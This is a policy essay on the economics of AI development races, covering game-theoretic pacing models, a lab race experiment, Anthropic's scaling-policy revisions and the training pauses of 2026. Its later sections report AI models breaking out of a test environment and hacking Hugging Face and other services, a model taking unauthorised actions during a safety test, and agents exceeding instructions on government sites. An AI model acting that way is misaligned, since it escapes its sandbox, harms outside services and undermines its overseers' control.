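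Gan's model is also less encouraging about commitments by a single company. If one company shows a little restraint, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how many companies there are and how large the prize is compared with what each company keeps if it survives without winning. With two companies, the other always slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what a surviving company keeps without winning, and with four, only if it is more than eight times as large.

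### Which part a law could remove

A law cannot stop companies from preferring an earlier payoff, and has no reason to, because they would prefer it even if they decided together. It could remove the pressure to outpace rivals by limiting every developer's pace. If all of them slow down equally, none loses its place by obeying. A well-chosen limit would also take account of the harm each company does to the others. The prize for winning would still exist, however, so a company would gain by speeding up if it could do so in secret.

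Other rules would address only one part of the problem. Mandatory insurance against catastrophes targets the harm to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would demand minimum safety measures because they do not face the same trade-off between speed and safety as the companies they insure. In Gan's scenario, making each company account for all of the hazard from its own research would more than halve the risk, but the race would still end in catastrophe a third of the time.

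A rule could also make the prize smaller. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to include a promise by developers to share very large profits. Sharing makes losing less painful, which lowers *e* in the model and gives developers less reason to cut safety. When Gan cuts the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's final value, the risk from racing falls from 75 to 49 percent.

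A rule that required more safety work but didn't limit the pace would remove neither part. If every company had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, Gan's racing companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would still fall, to about 54 percent, but the extra speed would offset some of the gain in safety.

In the model, making companies publish all their capability findings at once would remove both the contest and the harm to other companies, because nobody could get ahead and everyone's research would advance a shared frontier. In practice, companies would keep some findings private, and those they published would also reach foreign rivals.

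The "harm to others" in Gan's calculation includes only harm to the other companies. The calculation leaves out deaths and losses among the public, as well as benefits to customers. A pace that suited all three companies could therefore still be too fast or too slow for society.

### A race in the laboratory

The race models assume that decision-makers calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a test of how people behave in a simple race. It analyses the choices of 338 of the 471 participants recruited online. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

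Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more money. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

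Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 percent or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted that they would choose Safe more often at 90 percent. Players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small to moderate.

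The main positive finding came from analyses the researchers had not planned. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, depending on the statistical model. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it 65 to 70 percent of the time. In the planned analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

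The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed model, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had just chosen Safe. But if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect of being ahead was to increase those odds. In a simpler model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

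The experiment is weak evidence about AI companies. Every participant had a rival, so it cannot show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. The participants, whose average age was 28, played about ten rounds for a few pounds and could not harm outsiders, while a frontier developer has a board, lawyers and months to think. The result that seems most likely to hold for AI companies is that people tend to copy a rival's last move. This behavior fits an assurance game, but it is also common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

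### Whether the present pace is too fast for society

A critic can accept all of these models and still deny that AI development is too fast, because companies keep only part of the value of getting AI earlier. If an AI system helps find a drug two years sooner, much of the benefit goes to patients, and competition increases their share by lowering prices. A company therefore has too little reason to hurry, as well as too little reason to be careful. If companies chose a pace jointly, they would act like a cartel and choose one that suited them but was too slow for their customers.

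The critic can add that AI developers would also suffer in a catastrophe, so they have a strong reason to avoid one. Governments may also slow AI down too much, because export controls and tariffs spread the harm from delay over everyone while the politicians responsible get the credit. If all these errors roughly cancel out, the present pace may be about right, even though no one chose it with society in mind.

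Gan's figures give this objection some support. A month of delay is worth less when the total risk is lower. If the risk at full speed is 5 percent instead of 75 percent, another month is worth only 0.31 percent, barely more than the 0.25 percent that the companies lose by waiting. Gan's formulas then imply that the companies would jointly choose to take about 22 months instead of 18. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Any sizeable benefit of speed to customers could cancel such a small gain from waiting.

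However, the companies' interest rate is a poor measure of how much delay harms society. About five million people, or 0.06 percent of humanity, die each month. Suppose, in the critic's favor, that advanced AI would have saved all of them. At a total risk of 5 percent, a month of delay in Gan's model lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay saves more than 20 million lives in expectation, at least four times as many as would be lost by waiting.

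This rough calculation leaves out lost prosperity and the fact that many catastrophes would not kill everyone. It also depends heavily on how much a month of delay improves safety. In Gan's scenario, a month removes about 6 percent of the total hazard. If it removed only 1 percent, the delay would save about four million lives and lose up to five million, so the critic could be right. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only prolong the danger. No one has measured how much a month of delay reduces the hazard, and people who disagree about the right pace often seem to be disagreeing about this.

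Sharing the danger gives developers only limited reason to slow down, because most of the loss would fall on other people. A low risk does not slow them down either. In Gan's model, companies facing a 5 percent risk would go faster than the pace assumed at 75 percent, because they would have less to fear.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI developers called for a slower pace. This weakens an earlier objection to the claim that competition forces companies to go faster than they want. Critics had reasonably pointed out that if the claim were true, the companies would be expected to lobby for slower progress, and they were not doing so. But calls for a slower pace are easy to make, so this one is only weak evidence that the developers would welcome a binding limit.

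The objection is more persuasive against slowing AI down in general than against slowing it at the most dangerous stage. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which developers moving at full speed cross in only about the last three months. If this is roughly right, a rule that applied only to that stage could address much of the danger while delaying few of the earlier benefits, provided regulators recognised the stage before it ended.

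## When rivals can slow down without a government

In one-shot race models, such as that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each company chooses once how to balance speed and safety. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, watch their rivals and adjust. If slowing down now leads a rival to slow down later, a developer might benefit from restraint even without a law.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with two remarks made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

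In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops developing can never start again. In a companion model by the same two economists, companies can slow down, stop and speed up as often as they like. The companion model is closer to pacing, so it is the more direct test of whether profit-seeking companies need a regulator.

### The pacing model

Two companies each choose a speed between 0 (no progress) and 1 (full speed) at every moment. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as both companies stay at or below the safe level. Once the more capable company is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, with hazard rate *λ*. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whoever caused it. Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means moving along the safe level at speed *g*.

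Each unit of a company's own capability raises the logarithm of its profit by *α*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by *β*. If both companies race, their profits therefore grow at the positive rate *α* − *β*. If both pace, profits grow at the slower rate *g*(*α* − *β*), but without danger. Companies discount future profits at the rate *r*.

For two companies that start level at the safe level, and with current profit set to 1, the values of the two courses are:

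- both pace: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))
- both race: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

The hazard rate *λ* works like extra discounting, because a company that may soon lose everything has less reason to value later profits. If the hazard grows as the companies move further above the safe level, the effective hazard replaces *λ*. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount, and it is an average of the hazards along the race, weighted toward the early ones.

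If *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, *r* = 3 and the hazard *λ* is constant above the safe level, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400. Racing is worth 1/(2 + *λ*), which is 0.435 at a hazard of 0.3 and 0.370 at a hazard of 0.7.

### How much danger it takes

The main theorem gives two cutoffs for the effective hazard.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Pacing cannot last |
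| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Pacing and racing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1.0 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and universal racing is not |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both companies get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this, both are better off racing and have no shared interest in slowing down, a situation called Deadlock. A company that races gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, because a slower rival takes less of its profit and adds no danger. At a hazard of 0.3, racing therefore guarantees a company at least 0.435, so no promise or threat by its rival could keep it at a pace worth 0.400.

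At a hazard of 0.7, both companies would rather pace than race. They can sustain this if each paces for as long as the other does and races forever once either stops. A company that stops pacing then gets only 0.370, provided its rival notices at once. But racing is also stable. If one company expects the other to race whatever happens, slowing down alone does not make it safer, because the rival's models are just as dangerous. It would only earn less, and its value would fall from 0.370 to 0.270.

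The upper cutoff depends on what a company does when it is ahead. Suppose the leader is at the safe level and its rival is some way behind but will always race. If the leader slows down to speed *g*, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1.0 in the example, but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 1.0, the leader is better off slowing down even though the rival never will, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

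The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*. If companies took no profit from each other, *β* would be 0 and there would be no range in which they needed to coordinate. If *β* were 1.5 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper one would stay at 1.0. Companies have more reason to want mutual restraint when *β* is higher, because more of what each gains by racing comes out of the other's profits.

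Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With *g* = 0.8 they are 0.2 and 0.4, so companies facing a hazard of 0.7 would have good reason to pace. With *g* = 0.25 they are 0.75 and 1.5, and the same companies would race. Pacing is less attractive when the safe level rises slowly, because the companies have to give up more growth to stay within it.

These results assume the companies start at the safe level. If the frontier is already above it, both companies have to stop and wait for safety research to catch up, while the danger continues and their profits stand still. At a hazard of 0.7, waiting for a time *w* and then pacing is worth (1 − *e*^(−3.7*w*))/3.7 + 0.4*e*^(−3.7*w*). This falls below the 0.370 from racing once *w* is more than about 0.07 time units. At a hazard of 1.2, the longest acceptable wait is about 0.19 units. If the wait is longer than that, companies that are level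 with each other keep racing, even though this makes disaster certain eventually. Companies that might have paced if they had started early can therefore end up racing.

### The same race as three different games

It is useful to ask what would happen if the companies could not respond to each other. Suppose that each chooses once, at the safe level, whether to race or pace forever. The example then gives these values to a company:

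| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | It races, rival paces | It paces, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

The game is Deadlock at a hazard of 0.3, a prisoner's dilemma at 0.7 and an assurance game at 1.2.

A rival's ability to respond matters most at 0.7. A company that races gets 0.455 if its rival never reacts, but only 0.370 if the rival notices at once and races too. Fast reactions thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into something much like an assurance game.

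This helps with a dispute over which game AI developers are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the AI race with a nuclear arms race, which it treats as a true prisoner's dilemma. Axios reported in July 2026 that leading developers increasingly thought progress might soon make a slowdown necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. Those views would fit the middle range of the model, but they do not establish that developers are in it, because nobody has measured the hazard, the speed of safety research or the effect of one company's progress on another's profits well enough to tell.

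### Progress that rivals cannot see

A company can only respond to progress it knows about, and it may learn of a rival's burst of progress long after it began, because developers use and test models internally before releasing them. In an extension of the pacing model, each new AI model stays hidden for a time *L*, and starts to earn money and create danger only once it becomes public.

Suppose the hazard is 0.7 and one company secretly starts racing while the other keeps pacing. Once its first faster models come out, the company's profits grow at *α* − *gβ*, or 1.5. After discounting at 3 and allowing for the hazard, their value shrinks at a rate of 2.2. The rival discovers the deception after *L* and then races too. The first company's profits now grow at only *α* − *β*, or 1, so their value shrinks at 2.7, but the company keeps its lead because the rival cannot go faster than full speed.

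Adding up the two periods gives the value of secret racing:

(1 − *e*^(−2.2*L*))/2.2 + *e*^(−2.2*L*)/2.7

If *L* is 0, this is 1/2.7, or 0.370, the same as for open racing. It rises to 0.387 for a lag of 0.1 and to 0.411 for a lag of 0.3, which is more than the 0.400 from pacing. The two values are equal when *e*^(−2.2*L*) = 0.648, or *L* ≈ 0.20. If secret progress takes longer than this to be discovered, pacing breaks down.

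A lag of 0.20 gives the secret racer a permanent lead of about 0.1 units of capability. This makes its later profits about 10 percent higher than if both companies had raced from the start. The gain seems small, but the difference that keeps the companies from cheating, between 0.400 and 0.370, is small too.

The longest tolerable lag depends strongly on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
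|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

If a time unit were a year, a lag of 0.20 would be about ten weeks. This is not a deadline for real developers, because a discount rate of 3 a year would mean that a company valued a dollar of next year's profit at about five cents today, which is unrealistically impatient. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Companies that want to slow down can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, perhaps through an embedded evaluator.

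A developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and could also lose control of it. The assumption that hidden models are harmless until release is therefore a serious simplification, because hidden progress could cause a disaster before a rival could respond.

### When disclosure speeds up a rival

Disclosure can have the opposite effect if rivals learn from it that they are behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory that finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability. It can publish a warning, which helps others defend themselves, or stay silent. The warning contains no details of the laboratory's progress, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival can guess that the laboratory has moved ahead.

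A laboratory's warning confirms a danger, which makes speeding up less attractive to a rival. But it can also lead the rival to suspect that the laboratory has made progress, which makes speeding up more attractive. If the suspicion is strong enough, the rival speeds up after at least some warnings. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often than others.

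Paying laboratories to report dangers does not fully solve the problem. Over a range of rewards in Ding's model, doubling a laboratory's total benefit from reporting doubles the number of warnings, but also doubles the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce this effect.

Warnings still make an accident less likely on balance if a laboratory publishes them only to prevent one. The laboratory is also exposed to the danger from a faster rival, so it would publish a warning only if the better defences outweighed that danger. This can fail to hold when a government pays for reports, because a laboratory may then publish a warning for the money.

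Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is good evidence that news of progress can prompt a quick response, but it concerns mathematics rather than a race to build a more dangerous model. The evidence is less clear for Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its cybersecurity access programme, but the programme had been running since February, and the public record does not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

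Companies that agree to pace their development need to know whether each of them is keeping to the agreed speed. An outsider might be able to confirm this without publishing how capable a company's best model is or how the company built it. That would be hard if the agreement defined speed by test scores, because confirming compliance could then reveal how capable the model is.

Even news that a rival has stopped can have a drawback. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium even though disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a rival may be irrational and never stop. A company may then prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and quicker news makes waiting more attractive.

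In the paper's numerical example, a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes two time units to arrive on average, the two can agree to stop together, because that chance only needs to be about 9 percent. If news takes only 1.25 units, the minimum rises to about 11 percent and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Both minimums are so low because the example has a very high hazard.

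Faster news helps companies that trust each other somewhat more. The trust a company needs to stop before its rival does falls from about 17 to 13 percent over the same range. So transparency is probably useful once companies trust one another a reasonable amount, but it cannot completely replace trust.

### What a government could add

When the hazard is low, a government that wanted companies to pace would have to compel them. Arranging talks or checking promises would achieve nothing, because both companies prefer to race. Making a company pay for the damage afterwards would not be enough either. At a hazard of 0.3, a company would have to treat a disaster as costing one and two-thirds times its whole value before pacing became as attractive as racing, but it cannot lose more than its whole value. Whether compulsion would be justified depends on the harm to other people, which the model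 leaves out.

Between the cutoffs, a government could help companies move from racing to pacing by bringing them together and setting a common starting date. It could also require them to disclose internal progress quickly enough for rivals to respond. If that worked, fear of a renewed race would keep them pacing without fines, but if progress stayed hidden for too long, some penalty would be needed as well. At a hazard of 0.7, a company that raced against a permanently unsuspecting rival would gain about 14 percent of its value, so the penalty might not have to be enormous, though someone would still have to detect the racing.

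An industry body that the companies trusted could provide this coordination instead of a government, by setting a date and arranging inspections. In the middle range, the model therefore supports a role for some institution more clearly than it supports a law.

Above the upper cutoff, companies need less help to slow down. At a hazard of 1.2, even a secret racer whose rival never found out would get only 0.370, less than the 0.400 from pacing. But two level companies can still get stuck racing if each is convinced that the other will race regardless, because slowing down alone would leave the danger in place and lower a company's own value from 0.313 to 0.238. In the version with hidden progress, joint racing remains an equilibrium for level companies at every hazard. A credible public signal that both were slowing down could help.

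A government could also pay for safety research, which would make pacing cheaper and could lead companies to restrain themselves. It might have to order a pause if the frontier were already so far above the safe level that the companies would not wait. Nothing in the model suggests that they would ask for such an order, since by then both would prefer to race.

### Limits of the model

The model has only two companies, but Fudenberg and Koh note that one result from *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number. If everyone can see every stop immediately, each company can stop knowing that the others will see it and follow, until the last one stops too. But this argument depends on perfect visibility. With five developers, each has to worry about the internal models of four rivals, and one company that secretly keeps racing is enough to bring back the danger.

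The companies in this example also agree on how dangerous racing is. Suppose instead that one believes the hazard is 0.7 and the other 0.3. The second company values racing at 0.435 and will not pace, even if the first is willing. The less worried company then determines the danger to both, much as in Polborn's model of developers who fear disaster to different degrees. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)*, which models a race between countries, also leaves differing beliefs about how bad a disaster would be to future work. AI developers disagree a great deal about the danger, so this may be the most important objection to expecting them to restrain themselves.

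Nobody in the model controls the speed of safety research. Real developers decide how many people and computers to assign to it, and a race may draw both away. That would lower *g* and make pacing less attractive just when it was most needed. Some safety research may also require access to the most capable models. If so, slowing the frontier would slow safety research too, and the benefit of pacing would be smaller than in the model. The model also has a safe level that both companies can see, with no danger below it. Without such a clear line, two careful companies could easily disagree about whether one of them had gone too far.

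The companies count only their own losses, so their cooperation may not be safe for anyone else. Between the two cutoffs, sufficiently patient companies can earn more by taking turns, one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, this is possible if they discount the future at a rate between 1.0 and 1.3 instead of 3. Each tolerates the other's risky turn because its own comes next. A regulator who saw only that they had stopped racing each other could mistake this for restraint.

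## What one company can do alone

Supporters of a common rule argue that a frontier developer that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors and makes the public little safer. Anthropic nevertheless promised in 2023 to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 for much the same reason. Yet later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training, though no law required it.

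### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It set out safety levels for increasingly dangerous models and listed safeguards for each level, such as protection against theft and filters against misuse. Under the policy, if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release. This commitment did not depend on what its rivals did, except in an extreme emergency.

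The next major version, in October 2024, kept the promise but added an exception in a footnote. If a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 change was therefore less abrupt than it looked.

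Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. The lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but no outsider could have held it to the original interval.

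A promise to pause also needs a clear trigger. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. A company under pressure to release a model can easily resolve such doubts in its own favour.

### What version 3.0 changed

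The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, and in it the company attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

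Anthropic suggests that a lone pause could do harm, but the argument for a common rule requires only that it achieve little. In Gan's three-company model, a company that slows down alone still removes a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. For the pause to make things worse on balance, the company's presence at the frontier would have to make its rivals safer, or its research would have to depend on having the latest models. Either may be true, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier has an interest in believing it.

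The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It covers four kinds of capability:

| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Does it expect to meet its industry-wide standard alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections | Yes, but without a guarantee |
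| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier ones | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | It states no expectation |
| Sabotage the organisations that rely on them | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Automate or greatly speed up research in key fields, including AI | Attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test its models for dangerous goals | It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but gives no guarantee |

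Anthropic's plan and the industry-wide standard differ most on automated research. The standard calls for a strong argument that neither a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic plans to work towards unprecedented security. A company could complete every project in such a plan and still fall short of the standard.

In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its capability threshold for automated research. Under the original promise, missing safeguards at that point would have been a reason to stop.

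Anthropic replaced its duty to stop with requirements to explain its decisions. It must publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When this argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must both approve the report. External reviewers must examine reports on the most capable models if Anthropic withholds important information from the public version. They can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release.

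Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by May 2026, when it issued version 3.3. In version 3.1, Anthropic states that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.2 lets the trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. None of the listed changes restores the promise to pause.

### When rivals' conduct still counts

An appendix to version 3.0 keeps a conditional form of the promise. The appendix uses "highly capable" to mean models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The first three rows of this table summarise the appendix, and the last row describes a situation the appendix doesn't cover.

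| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and clearly no rival is about to have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
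| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close, and at least one cannot make a strong safety argument | No promise to delay |

The second promise is what one would expect from a player in an assurance game. But it applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant rival meets the standard, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were four rivals and each had an independent 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four did would be only 66 percent.

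Under the first promise, a leading company uses its lead as time for safety work, which is probably the most it can do without help. But the promise gives followers little reason to slow down, because the delay ends once one of them catches up. With OpenAI and Google as close as they were in late 2026, Anthropic would also struggle to show that it had a clear lead. The situation in the last row may therefore be the most likely, and it is where the old promise would have mattered most.

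OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

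OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's, but it is easy to be more protective than a careless rival. If several companies have such clauses, one developer's weak safeguards can give each of the others a reason to weaken theirs. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI planned a new version of its framework, so this clause may change.

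### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics called the new policy a broken promise, and in the ordinary sense it was one. People may have joined Anthropic, bought its products or opposed stricter laws because they thought it would stop if it had to. The promise mattered mainly for times when safety and competition seriously conflicted, because a company will do what already suits it without a promise. Anthropic dropped the commitment before such a conflict had tested it.

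In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change and explained it. A company that kept the old wording while planning to reinterpret it in a crisis would have misled the public more. Keeping the old promise could also have done harm if Anthropic's rivals were much less careful. But defending the decision this way concedes that a company cannot be relied on to restrain itself when its rivals do not. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the episode is fairly good evidence for that part of the case for a law.

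Anthropic similarly wrote in the policy that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations was probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers, through national regulation or, in the shorter term, independent auditors and standards bodies.

A company's policy can be useful even if the company later abandons it. If several developers adopt a safeguard voluntarily, legislators learn that it is workable, and companies find it harder to call it impossible.

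### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the main positive case for acting alone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee AI. Its responsible practices also attract good researchers, which encourages other companies to adopt similar practices.

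One company can influence its competitors partly through hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", Amodei writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The mechanism is plausible because companies compete fiercely for researchers. But this account of the strategy's success comes from Amodei, who chose it, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Candidates can also reward only what they can see, such as a published safety policy, and they usually can't see a decision to spend three more weeks testing an unreleased model. The strategy may even have the opposite effect if the careful company hires so many cautious researchers that its rivals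 have fewer people left to argue for safety.

The history of company safety policies fits fairly well with the idea that one company's practices can spread to others. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its policy. But governments were asking for such documents then, so OpenAI might have written one anyway. Weaker practices may spread in the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote that tied its safeguards to what rivals did, and within about six months both Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar clauses. This does not prove that either company copied Anthropic, but companies that watch one another's policies can learn from the exceptions as well as the commitments.

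Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but being ahead also speeds up the field. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and adds that a company not in the lead can still have some influence.

In Gan's scenario, an extra month removes about 6 percent of the total hazard. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier made the whole industry reach the dangerous stage one month sooner, its example would therefore have to reduce the hazard from all developers by roughly 6 percent to compensate. If the industry got there six months sooner, the reduction would have to be far larger. Anthropic's claim that its existence makes AI safer depends on how much it speeds up the industry and how much its example reduces the hazard, and no one has measured either.

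### Delays and pauses in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A limited release can help even if rivals do not slow down, because defenders need only a head start. It delays sales rather than research, so Anthropic could keep building the next model.

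OpenAI delayed its Astra model for similar reasons. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model, which was still in development. OpenAI's own framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The delay was short, and OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, five weeks after the announcement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that so many people were using Astra by then that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. The delay may have lost OpenAI some customers, but evidently not enough to leave it with spare capacity.

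The summer's training pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

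OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The company then checked each piece of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a monetary figure.

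OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company could therefore do about 17 percent less of the monitored work. A two-week pause takes up only 4 percent of a year, so monitoring may be a larger handicap for that work than the pause. A rival that did not monitor its models would keep the advantage for as long as it avoided a serious accident.

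Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. In April, it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work, which suggests it was giving up some product development even before the incidents.

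OpenAI announced a second pause in training on September 25. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites during the summer. In one case, they found public information about the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had more safeguards in place, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

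Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). If that is right, the pause began several days before OpenAI announced it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access. OpenAI's statement about great cost concerned the summer's work, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of the shorter September pause.

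### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also let outsiders watch its work without slowing down. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers admit embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees'. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

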